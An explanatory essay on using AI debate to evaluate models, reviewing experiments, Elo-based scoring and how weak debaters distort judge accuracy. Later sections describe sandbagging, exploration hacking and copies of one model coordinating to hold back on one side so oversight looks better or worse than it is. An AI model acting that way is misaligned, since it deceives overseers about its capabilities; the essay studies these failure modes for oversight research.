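# Getting debaters to argue at full strength when debate is used to evaluate AI models

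## What a debate evaluation measures and what training would have added

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do reads the exchange and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check directly. A judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once a rival system points it out. Debate was proposed as a training method, in which the judge's verdict would serve as the reward and both systems would learn to argue better over many debates.

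Many experiments since then have skipped the training. Researchers prompt existing language models to play the two debaters and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Such a debate evaluation takes far less work than a training run, but it still assumes that each debater argued as well as it could, which training was supposed to ensure.

### The hidden story

For example, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tests debate on reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction short stories, typically about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Only the debaters can read the story, so the judge has to rely on what they choose to reveal. Each question comes with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The researchers kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly,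 so there is little doubt about which answer is right.

A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and each may use up to 150 words. When a debater quotes the story, a program looks for an exact match in the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels matching passages "verified" and the rest "unverified", and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes. A debater can still quote selectively, but an invented passage will fail the check. Both debaters work from nearly identical prompts. The "honest side" is the debater defending the correct answer and the "dishonest side" is the other, regardless of what either model believes.

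For comparison, the researchers ran consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant gets 300 words a turn, which keeps the transcript's length comparable to a debate's. It argues for the wrong answer in half of the runs, so the judge cannot simply accept its answer.

| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
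| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| None | 60% | 48% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate recovered much but not all of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements of 47 questions. The 60% figure for humans without help comes from a separate experiment, with 480 judgements of 24 questions. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants, and each of its arguments was the most persuasive of sixteen samples.

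Those results come from 2024 models, on a task that suits debate unusually well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides and hid no text from anyone. The debates concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and roughly half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy barely changed it. Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall just short of statistical significance. The gap between 57.6% and the earlier 88% doesn't show that debate has got worse, because the judges' starting beliefs and the source of the debaters' advantage both differ. Nobody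 trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts in either experiment.

### Why honest argument should win

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements, and then a judge names the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, lying is a poor strategy against a capable opponent, who can refute the lie and win. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical question and hope that the conclusion follows if the premise is true.

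In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because each side has an incentive to raise the fact that hurts the other most. If Bob never mentions the expedited service, the judge settles on Alaska and can't tell from the transcript that anything is missing.

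The same dependence shows up in the formal version. Let H be a judge that can run only a quick computation, let q be the question, x Alice's statement and y Bob's reply. Alice has a winning statement when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is something she can say that satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies. The "for all y" stands for a Bob who finds a refutation whenever one exists. Put in his place a Bob who produces one particular reply, b(x), and the condition weakens to ∃x H(q, x, b(x)) = 1, which a false answer can meet. A weak Alice does corresponding damage to the "there exists". With more rounds the quantifiers alternate, and with optimal play debate can settle any problem in PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time). But every added round brings in another quantifier, and with it another assumption about how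 well somebody plays.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) brings the result closer to real systems by limiting the debaters' computing time. If the first player is defending the correct answer, some strategy within those limits wins with at least a fixed probability, whatever the opponent does. The paper uses this to justify training by self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other. The result shows only that a good strategy exists, so a model that has never trained on the game may not play it.

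The 2018 paper got strong play through search, without training the players. In its small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two players chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The players picked each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which is feasible when a move is a single pixel. Nobody can search through possible paragraphs of English that thoroughly, so in natural-language debates strong play has to come from something else, which in the original proposal is training.

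### What the reward does

Suppose the honest debater in the hidden-story game has found a passage that nearly settles the question. To use invented numbers, the judge picks the debater's answer 90% of the time if it presents the passage and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If winning earns a reward of 1 and losing earns 0, leaving the passage out lowers the debater's expected reward by 0.4. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earned more reward more likely, so over many debates the model should come to use such passages. The opponent's training adds to the pressure. When a debater fails to refute a lie, its opponent earns reward for lying, which makes further lies more likely, so the debater loses more and more reward by leaving them unrefuted.

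In a one-off evaluation, the omission harms the verdict just as much but doesn't affect the model, because its weights aren't updated. Only the prompt's instruction to win pushes the model to use the passage.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have converged in training on the weak judge's signal. They present their own study, which used only prompted models across nine tasks and about five million model calls, as a proxy. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. The experiment cannot show whether trained debaters would have done better on those tasks.

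Training with a reward for winning penalises only those omissions that change who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show formally that a debater may have many strategies that keep its chance of winning above some acceptable level, and that it can choose among them to serve another purpose. Training therefore discourages withholding a decisive argument but has much less effect on which of several sufficient arguments the judge hears.

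The reward also cannot strengthen an argument that the model never produces. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect training to move debaters towards equilibrium because it rewards good play, but they name exploration hacking as the main obstacle. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain high-reward behaviour, for example by withholding a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it, so training has nothing to reinforce. Their safety case requires separate evidence that the debaters have reached equilibrium, and they say nobody yet knows how to get it robustly.

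Training also rewards debaters for whatever persuades the judge, including arguments that exploit its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems against a weaker, fixed judge. A model training alone soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer and led to higher accuracy, but without constraints on the players, the critic could learn to exploit the judge instead. So training makes debaters try harder to persuade the particular judge they train against. A prompted debater has had less practice at finding that judge's weak spots, but this also gives us less reason to think it made its best case.

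### What a verdict may stand for

Evaluators put verdicts to different uses, and a weak debater spoils each of them in its own way.

Sometimes the evaluator has no answer key and uses the debate to find the answer, taking whichever one the judge picks. The judge may pick the wrong answer if the honest debater argues badly. When the dishonest debater argues badly, the judge picks the right answer, but the evaluator will probably trust it more than they should, since it was never seriously challenged. These two cases look the same to the evaluator because in both, one debater made the better case and won.

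The experiments of Khan, Kenton and Carro tested the debate protocol on questions whose answers were already known. They used judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, to measure whether debate helps. A weak dishonest debater inflates judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues point out that a model that gave up whenever it had to defend the wrong answer would produce 100% accuracy and a useless protocol. If the honest debater is weak, accuracy falls, which can make a sound protocol look worthless. Inflated accuracy is a real concern because developers fine-tune commercial models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues note that this may weaken the dishonest debater in their own results.

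A verdict can also support a claim about the model. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) ranks models by how many debates they win over benchmark questions, with every model debating every other in both roles. A model that argues below its ability is ranked too low, and its rivals look better than they are. Because wins are relative, the ranking might not change at all if every model held back to the same degree. Holding back may be tolerable when the goal is a ranking. It is much worse when the claim is about danger, such as how well a model could defend flawed work to a human reviewer, because a weak performance then makes the model look safer than it is.

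### One transcript, two explanations

A debater may fall short of its ability for two quite different reasons. Under-elicitation means that the evaluator failed to bring the ability out: the prompt was poor, there were too few samples, or earlier training left the model awkward at the task or reluctant to defend a falsehood. Sandbagging is deliberate. Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, describes it as an AI strategically performing worse than it would if it tried its hardest, and he gives debate as an example. Asked to argue for a good proposal, the model pretends that it cannot think of good reasons; asked to attack a bad one, it fails to find the flaw it knows about. (A model that simply lacks the ability is doing neither, and no better prompt will help.)

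It is hard to tell from a transcript which of these happened. In the hidden-story experiment, human judges chose wrongly in 12% of debates, and Khan and colleagues checked every one of those transcripts against the story. In 67% of them the honest side had chosen its quotations poorly, often leaving out a decisive line or repeating one it had already used. Some of these debates had other faults, including inattentive judges. The researchers concluded that their debaters were far from optimal, which is surely the natural reading for 2024 models working through a long text. But a debater trying to lose without being noticed would write much the same thing, a fluent argument built on the second-best quotation.

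A single transcript can't show whether a model argued weakly because of a clumsy prompt or because it was sandbagging, since the two explanations differ only in how the model would have argued under other conditions. A better prompt should help if the first one was clumsy. But a sandbagging model already understood the first prompt, and may argue just as weakly when given a better one. For this reason, Roger puts more hope in training than in prompting, though his evidence comes from models that researchers built to hold back. It may be easier to get full effort from those models than from one that holds back for reasons of its own.

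Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to equilibrium would be "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human", and admitted that this was far from a solid argument. There is little reason to assume that an untrained pair is even close to equilibrium. Khan's team had the story, so they could see which line the debater had passed over. But an evaluator whose debaters are arguing about a research plan or an unfamiliar technology has no such text to check against, and may never learn that a debater missed a better argument.

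## How one weak debater changes the verdict

How much a weak debater can change the verdict depends on how well its opponent argues. Researchers measure this by treating each debate as a game that the judge scores and rating the debaters the way chess players are rated.

### Win rates and ratings

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues ran each debate twice, swapping the debaters' answers the second time, and averaged the two win rates. The debater with the higher average is the more persuasive. An evaluator can compute win rates without an answer key, and so can use them on questions that nobody has settled.

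A win rate describes a debater only in relation to one opponent. Elo ratings combine many win rates into a single number per debater, chosen so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one debater beats the other. If the two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time, and a debater with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91%. The 10 and the 400 in the formula are conventions from chess, as Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan's team assigned it to Claude 2.1 writing one draft of each argument. They ran a tournament of 40 matches among 20 debaters, all variants of four models, and searched for the ratings whose predicted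 win rates were closest to the observed ones.

A single rating can hide the problem, because a model may defend true answers well and false ones badly. Khan and colleagues therefore also counted each debater as two players, with one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. When an honest side meets a dishonest side,

P(judge picks the truth) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_incorrect − E_correct)/400)).

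If copies of one model play both sides, the predicted judge accuracy depends on E_correct − E_incorrect, the model's rating when arguing for the correct answer minus its rating when arguing for an incorrect one. This difference measures how much easier it is to win with the truth. The 76% accuracy that Khan's team obtained with a model judge corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. In their tournament, the advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters on a wider range of tasks. All five did better with the correct answer, but their advantage did not clearly grow with persuasiveness.

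These ratings also depend on the judge. In one match between a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater and one of the strongest GPT-4-Turbo debaters, the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater won 18% of the debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged them and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. Those win rates imply rating gaps of about 260 and 145 points. The gap is smaller with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge because a judge that often misses the better argument makes the debaters look closer in skill.

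### Weakening one side

Suppose the debater arguing for the correct answer starts with an advantage of 100 points, and one or both debaters then argue 200 points below their ability. The starting advantage is invented, but the 200-point loss is realistic. Khan and colleagues found a gap of that size between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo when each used the best of sixteen sampled arguments.

| Who argues below ability | Advantage of the truth | Judge accuracy |
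|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 64% |
| Honest side | −100 | 36% |
| Dishonest side | 300 | 85% |
| Both sides | 100 | 64% |

The judge is wrong on most questions when the honest debater is weak, but the same judge and rules look excellent when the dishonest debater is the weak one. An evaluator who sees only an accuracy of 85% can't tell whether the truth was very easy to defend on those questions or the dishonest debater hardly tried.

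Cross-play, in which different models debate each other, can expose a model that is unusually bad at defending falsehoods, because it will lose more often in that role than its rivals and get a lower rating for defending incorrect answers. But ratings only compare the debaters in the tournament with one another. If every model has had similar honesty training and lies equally badly, all their ratings for defending incorrect answers will be low, and the fitted advantage of the truth will be the same as if the truth really were that easy to defend.

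Engels and colleagues use the formula to rate the judge against the debaters, rather than the debaters against each other. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges got higher ratings, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed with capability. That is encouraging for oversight, but a judge's rating also rises when the judge wins only because the dishonest debater made little effort. The researchers acknowledge that their simple form of debate assumes both debaters will "faithfully engage", and that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

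A weak opponent may also leave the judge no better off than having no opponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no benefit from adding a critic in two of five model pairings, the two in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When both sides are weak

Weakening both debaters equally can make the verdict less accurate. The last row of the table shows no change when 200 is subtracted from both ratings, because the formula uses only the difference between them. But in a real debate, the same lapse may hurt one side more than the other. Suppose a single passage in a hidden story settles the question and both debaters read too carelessly to find it. The honest side loses its best evidence, while the dishonest side no longer has to explain it away. The judge must then choose between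 two vague arguments, and accuracy falls towards 50%.

Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters with human judges. The Claude 2.1 debater was rated 79 and the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater −60, both well below the team's main debater at 141. Over 519 judgements of debates and consultancies, judges were less accurate with either weak debater than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where debate accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Some of the drop may come from harder questions, since each experiment used new ones. The two weak debaters also produced very similar results, even though their ratings were further apart than those of Claude 2.1 and the main debater. Those ratings came from model judges, and people evidently find different things persuasive. An evaluator who uses a model judge to certify debaters as strong shouldn't assume that they are equally strong in front of a person.

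In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) deliberately made some debaters weak. They kept one small model fixed and evolved the instructions that told it how to argue, discarding the less persuasive half in each generation. For one family of instructions, named "Inept", they discarded the more persuasive half instead. Across all families, ratings correlated with judge accuracy on new questions at 0.892, so the judge was less accurate with two inept debaters than with two skilled ones. The plot behind this figure comes from a run with only ten questions, and including the Inept family probably makes the correlation look stronger.

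Two equally weak debaters affect the verdict less when the judge has other ways to find the answer. Kenton's team compared debaters ranging from a small open model to Gemini 1.5 Pro, using only their opening arguments. On tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, accuracy varied much less from debater to debater, perhaps because the judge could fall back on its own knowledge.

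### What concessions do to the score

A debater concedes when it undermines its own case or admits that its assigned answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that models do this much more often when arguing the dishonest side, and attributed this to training that rewards honesty.

Let c be the share of debates in which the dishonest side concedes, and assume that the judge gets all of those right. If judge accuracy in the remaining debates is a, the accuracy that the evaluator measures is

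c + (1 − c)a.

If a judge is right in 60% of debates where both sides argue in earnest, and the dishonest side concedes in 30% of all debates, measured accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. The honest side's apparent advantage rises from about 70 to 164 Elo points, even though the judge is no better.

When the dishonest side always concedes, c equals 1 and a drops out of the formula. The protocol is then 100% accurate but useless, as Khan and colleagues warned. A concession only reveals what the model already believes, so it can't help with questions the model can't answer.

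An evaluator who counts the concessions can reverse the calculation. If m is the measured accuracy, then a = (m − c)/(1 − c), which turns the 72% back into 60%. The corrected figure may be too low, since models probably concede most on questions where the falsehood is hardest to defend, which leaves the questions that are harder to judge. Some concessions are also difficult to count because the debater never admits defeat, even though the judge doesn't get a real contest. Carro and colleagues, for example, worried that debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, so they required each side to keep to one line of reasoning.

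Concessions that raise judge accuracy can lower a debater's win rate. Suppose the conceding debater meets an equally skilled opponent that never concedes. When it argues for the truth, it still wins 60% of the time. When it argues for the falsehood, it concedes 30% of these debates, so it wins 28% instead of 40%. Its average win rate falls from 50% to 44%, even though judge accuracy in debates between its own copies has risen from 60% to 72%. This is why Khan and colleagues recommend choosing debaters by their rating and not by judge accuracy. If the opponent concedes just as readily, both debaters' averages return to 50% and win rates no longer reveal the problem.

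### Reading the wrong verdicts

Khan's team checked 161 wrong verdicts out of 953 judgements, covering both consultancies and debates. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to produce the key passage. In a debate, the honest debater can produce that passage, but it quoted poorly in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts and failed to answer its opponent's arguments properly in 26%. The judge overlooked or misread something in 25%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one debate could have several faults.

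Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and the honest side's poor evidence contributed to about two-thirds of those errors, or about 8% of all debates. If the honest side had chosen better quotations, accuracy could have risen from 88% to at most about 96%. The gain would probably have been smaller, because some of those debates had other faults too.

This kind of analysis can find weakness only on the honest side. When the judge picks the wrong answer, the dishonest side has won, so it presumably argued well enough. If the dishonest side argues badly, the judge will probably pick the right answer, and the transcript will be among the 88% that the researchers had no reason to read.

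Also reading the debates that judges decided correctly might not show whether a weak debater changed the verdict. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held debates between people, many of them from New York University's debate team, about stories hidden from the judges. Judges were right in 84% of the debates, and the researchers acknowledge that mistakes by the dishonest side may explain part of that figure. To check, they would have had to invent a better lie for each debate, then guess whether the honest side would have failed to refute it and whether the judge would have believed it.

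### Why GPT-4 debaters first showed no benefit

The same study gives an early example of how weak debaters can distort a comparison. When people played the experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 played them, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so having an opponent seemed not to help.

GPT-4 debated poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had already appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges also rated debaters on a five-point scale for how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments. GPT-4 averaged 1.6, and human debaters averaged 2.5.

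GPT-4 was also bad at lying, which affected the comparison between debate and consultancy. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant was lying and 87% of the time when GPT-4 was. When GPT-4 was telling the truth, they were right only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives the consultant away, whereas judges never fully stop suspecting an honest consultant. If GPT-4 had lied as successfully as the human consultants and nothing else had changed, accuracy in consultancy would have been about 67%, and the same debates would have shown a benefit of 11 points. A better liar would also have made the debates harder to judge, so the real benefit might have been smaller. Still, playing the dishonest role badly raises judges' accuracy in consultancy as well as in debate, and may raise it more in consultancy.

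A few months later, Khan's team got a better result with GPT-4-Turbo, 88% for debate against 78% for consultancy. Stronger debaters might explain the difference. Khan's team used a newer model, spent weeks revising the prompts and picked the best of sixteen samples for each argument, whereas Michael and colleagues say they may not have optimised GPT-4's prompt enough.

But the two studies also used different judges and procedures. In the earlier one, judges wrote to the debaters between rounds, decided when to stop, and learned the correct answer after every debate. In the later one, judges saw exactly three rounds, got no feedback after their initial training, and in some debates could not ask questions.

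The newer model and the extra sampling can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used the same 32,000-token version of GPT-4 as the earlier study, with no selection among samples, and debate still beat consultancy over 567 judgements. The remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the format, the judges and chance. The earlier study had so few GPT-4 debates and consultancies that a rough 95% interval for the effect of debate runs from 15 points worse to 10 points better, which only just includes the benefit that Khan's team later found.

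### Scoring each role separately

Judge accuracy can also be high without any oversight, a weakness that a different measure can fix. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which the model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this protocol would have an accuracy above 90%.

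They propose to measure the agent score difference instead. The evaluator runs the protocol once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with the agent arguing for the false one, and records how strongly the judge ends up believing the agent each time. The agent score difference is

log p_true − log p_false,

where p_true is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the agent defend it, and p_false is the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the agent defend that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both, so the all-trusting protocol scores zero, as it should.

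The measure therefore removes the effect of which answer a model prefers to defend, but not the effect of how well it defends the answer it gets. Suppose p_true stays at 0.8, but the model lies half-heartedly, so that the judge's probability for the false answer, p_false, falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The score more than triples, from 0.29 to 0.98. If the model all but concedes and p_false falls to 0.05, the score reaches 2.77, and under full concession it has no upper limit. A poor performance in the honest role lowers the score. If p_true falls to 0.5 while p_false stays at 0.6, the score is −0.18, and the protocol seems to reward lying. Halving both original probabilities leaves the score at 0.29, just as subtracting 200 points from both ratings left accuracy unchanged.

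When identical debaters write at the same time, the agent score difference is judge accuracy on another scale, so a weak dishonest side inflates it for the same reason it inflates accuracy. Swapping the sides produces the same debate, so p_false is 1 − p_true and the score becomes log(p_true/(1 − p_true)). Multiplying the score by about 174 gives the truth's advantage in Elo points. For example, an accuracy of 64% corresponds to a score of 0.58 and an advantage of 100 points.

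Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a version of the score that can't exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The low consultancy scores mean that false arguments persuaded the judge nearly as well as true ones, so the models could argue effectively for a wrong answer when nobody contradicted them. It is harder to tell whether they argued as well as they could against an opponent with the correct solution, because a high debate score could come from a strong refutation or from a dishonest debater that gave up after hearing one. The researchers say that such results, including those of earlier debate experiments, depend on models being able to simulate truthful and untruthful behaviour "reasonably well".

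## Assigning the two sides: one model or two

In most debate evaluations, one model plays both debaters. The evaluator runs two copies, gives them opposite answers to defend and hides each copy's private reasoning from the other. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy for this arrangement, as the accuracy of a judge J over matches (D, D, J), where a single model D defends both answers. Using two different models gives the evaluator less control over how evenly matched the debaters are, but some protection against a model that holds back.

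### Why evaluators use copies

Two copies of a model have the same general ability, so a false answer can't win just because the better debater defended it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that defending the truth is worth 100 Elo points. With two copies, the judge is right 64% of the time. Now replace one copy with a model that is 200 points weaker, and let each model defend the truth on half of the questions. The judge is right 85% of the time when the stronger model has the truth and 36% of the time when the weaker one does, for an average of 60%. If the gap is 400 points, the average drops to 55%. As the gap widens, the verdict depends more on which model debates better and less on which answer is correct.

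Judges may also prefer one model's writing to another's. Kenton and colleagues found that both their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general capabilities would suggest. They suspect a form of self-preference, in which a judge favours text from its own model family. When the debaters are copies of one model, any such preference cancels out as long as the model writes in the same style on both sides. If it becomes vague or hedges when it defends a falsehood, the judge can still react to the difference.

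### What each swap removes

When two different models debate, swapping their answers removes the advantage of defending the easier answer, and Khan's team calculated win rates this way. Swapping adds nothing when the debaters are two copies of one model writing at the same time, because it only repeats the same contest with the names exchanged.

Swapping the order changes only which debater the judge reads first. Khan's team had its model judges read every transcript in both orders, because those judges tended to favour an answer based on its position. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues also swapped the arguments, turning 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

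The order of the answers matters most when the correct one always appears in the same place. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team put the correct answer first whenever it judged a debate only once. A judge that always picked the first answer would then score 100%. Kenton's team randomised the order instead. It also tried running each question in both orders, which did not significantly change average accuracy and made the results only slightly less variable. The judges still favoured one position, and did so more in debate than in other formats, but with a random order this bias favoured the correct answer about as often as the wrong one.

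Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising is enough, which halves the judging needed for a large set of questions. Randomising is less satisfactory when the evaluator needs the answer to one particular question, because the bias still helps one of the answers and chance only decides which. In that case it is worth running both orders.

The order swap works only if both debaters write at the same time. In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to the first, so the exchange makes no sense in reverse and the evaluator has to run a new debate in which the other side opens. Going second can be a considerable advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran 290 sequential debates for each of six pairs of models, and in five of the pairs the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates. Kenton's team found no significant difference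 in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. Both findings can hold because an advantage for the second speaker can change who wins many debates but leave average accuracy much the same, as long as the honest side speaks second half the time.

### Copies share their beliefs

When two copies of a model defend opposite answers, at most one is arguing for what the model believes. Usually that is the honest side. But if the model is mistaken about the question, the dishonest side argues sincerely and the honest side has to defend an answer it thinks is false. Experiments that record only which answer is correct can't distinguish these cases.

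The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues measured the models' beliefs first. The researchers collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. Then they rephrased the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

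Every model then debated every other. In the simultaneous debates, each model defended both positions on each question, with three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the transcripts in both orders. The overall ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers then rated each model separately for arguing with and against its beliefs, and all four rated higher when arguing with their beliefs.

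The size of the effect varied a lot between models. In the sequential debates, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally persuasive when each argued for its own belief, yet o3's overall rating was 108 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 6. If an overall rating is roughly the average of a model's two role ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 would have been rated about 200 points lower than o3 when arguing against its beliefs, though this is only a rough inference. The effect also depended on the format. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating fell relatively little when it argued against its beliefs in sequential debates, but it fell sharply in simultaneous ones.

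Debaters may have done better with positions they agreed with partly because the judge agreed too, and not only because models argue less well for positions they reject. In the simultaneous debates, the judge ruled on each question 24 times and sided with its more frequent choice 84.5% of the time on average, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. Some positions kept winning whichever debater defended them. If similar training has given the judge and the debaters similar moral views, a debater that argues for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's belief as well. The researchers accept that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but how much of the advantage came from them can't be determined from the ratings.

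A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that one model had written about the same question, one for its belief and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence, with p-values below 0.0001 on all three criteria. The preference could still be small, because each criterion had 1,740 comparisons (three pairs per question from each of four models), enough for a split of about 55 to 45 to produce such a p-value. On a fourth criterion, GPT-5-chat had to pick the less aggressive argument, and it chose the one against the model's belief 46.4% of the time, so the models attacked their opponents slightly more when arguing against their beliefs.

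Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, which can look like quality, though they doubt that findings about human liars apply to language models. The models don't seem to have held back when arguing for positions they rejected. Their arguments were clear and well supported but still lost more often, as one would expect if the judge mostly agreed with the other side. An evaluator also shouldn't rely on quality scores for separate arguments to show that the dishonest side was strong, because in this experiment the arguments with better scores were less persuasive.

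These results are weak evidence of whether a model will defend a factual falsehood. Honest people often argue the other side of a moral dilemma, and the prompts also forbade the debaters to concede. Honesty training may interfere much more when the assigned answer is plainly untrue. Using the same model for both sides doesn't help with this, because both copies have had the same training but only one has to say something false.

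### A shared model that holds back

If a model is inclined to sandbag, a copy of it arguing the other side will be too. Debate training uses the reward to set the copies against each other, but in an evaluation only the prompt makes them opponents. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learns both to propose solutions and to criticize them, and the two roles' rewards always add up to 1. If the proposer wins six of the judge's eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, so neither role can help the other without losing reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

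The copies can coordinate without exchanging messages. They have the same weights and nearly the same prompt, so any reasoning that leads one to hold back will probably occur to the other. What they can achieve depends on which side holds back and on what the model knows.

| Where the model holds back | Effect on the verdict | What the model must know |
|---|---|---|
| On both sides | Accuracy is unchanged if both lose equal strength, and falls towards 50% if the judge needed evidence that neither side presents | That it is in a debate it wants to spoil |
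| Only on the honest side | The judge picks the wrong answer more often, and debate looks unreliable | That its assigned answer is correct |
| Only on the dishonest side | The judge picks the right answer more often, and oversight looks better than it is | That its assigned answer is incorrect |

A model can hold back on one side only if it can tell which side it is on. In the same example, arguing for the truth adds 100 points and holding back subtracts 200. A model that always recognises the correct answer can cut judge accuracy from 64% to 36% by arguing weakly whenever it has that answer. If the model is right about only 71% of the questions, it argues weakly for the incorrect answer on the other 29%, and judge accuracy falls only to about 50%. If it is right about 88%, judge accuracy falls to 42%. (Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 71% and 88% of the time on two of the task types that Kenton's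 team used.) A model can hold back on both sides even when it doesn't know the answer.

Of the three strategies, arguing weakly on the dishonest side is probably the hardest to notice, because it looks just like the effect of ordinary honesty training.

### Two different models

When a different model argues each side, the two debaters no longer share a disposition to hold back. This is of limited help in a single debate, because if the debater defending the correct answer leaves out the decisive evidence, its opponent has no reason to supply it, whichever model the opponent is. Repeating the debate with the answers swapped protects against this, because the other model then defends the correct answer and can present what the first one left out.

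The judge misses the evidence only if both models withhold it when their turn comes. Suppose each would do so on 30% of questions. If they decide independently, both withhold it on 9% of questions, but if they are copies that always decide alike, both withhold it on 30%. Different models trained on similar data may not decide independently, in which case the figure would be between 9% and 30%.

Running the debate twice, with the models swapping sides, is useful even without an answer key. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer won regardless of which model defended it. If the judge instead picks the same model both times, the result shows which model is more persuasive but doesn't establish which answer is correct.

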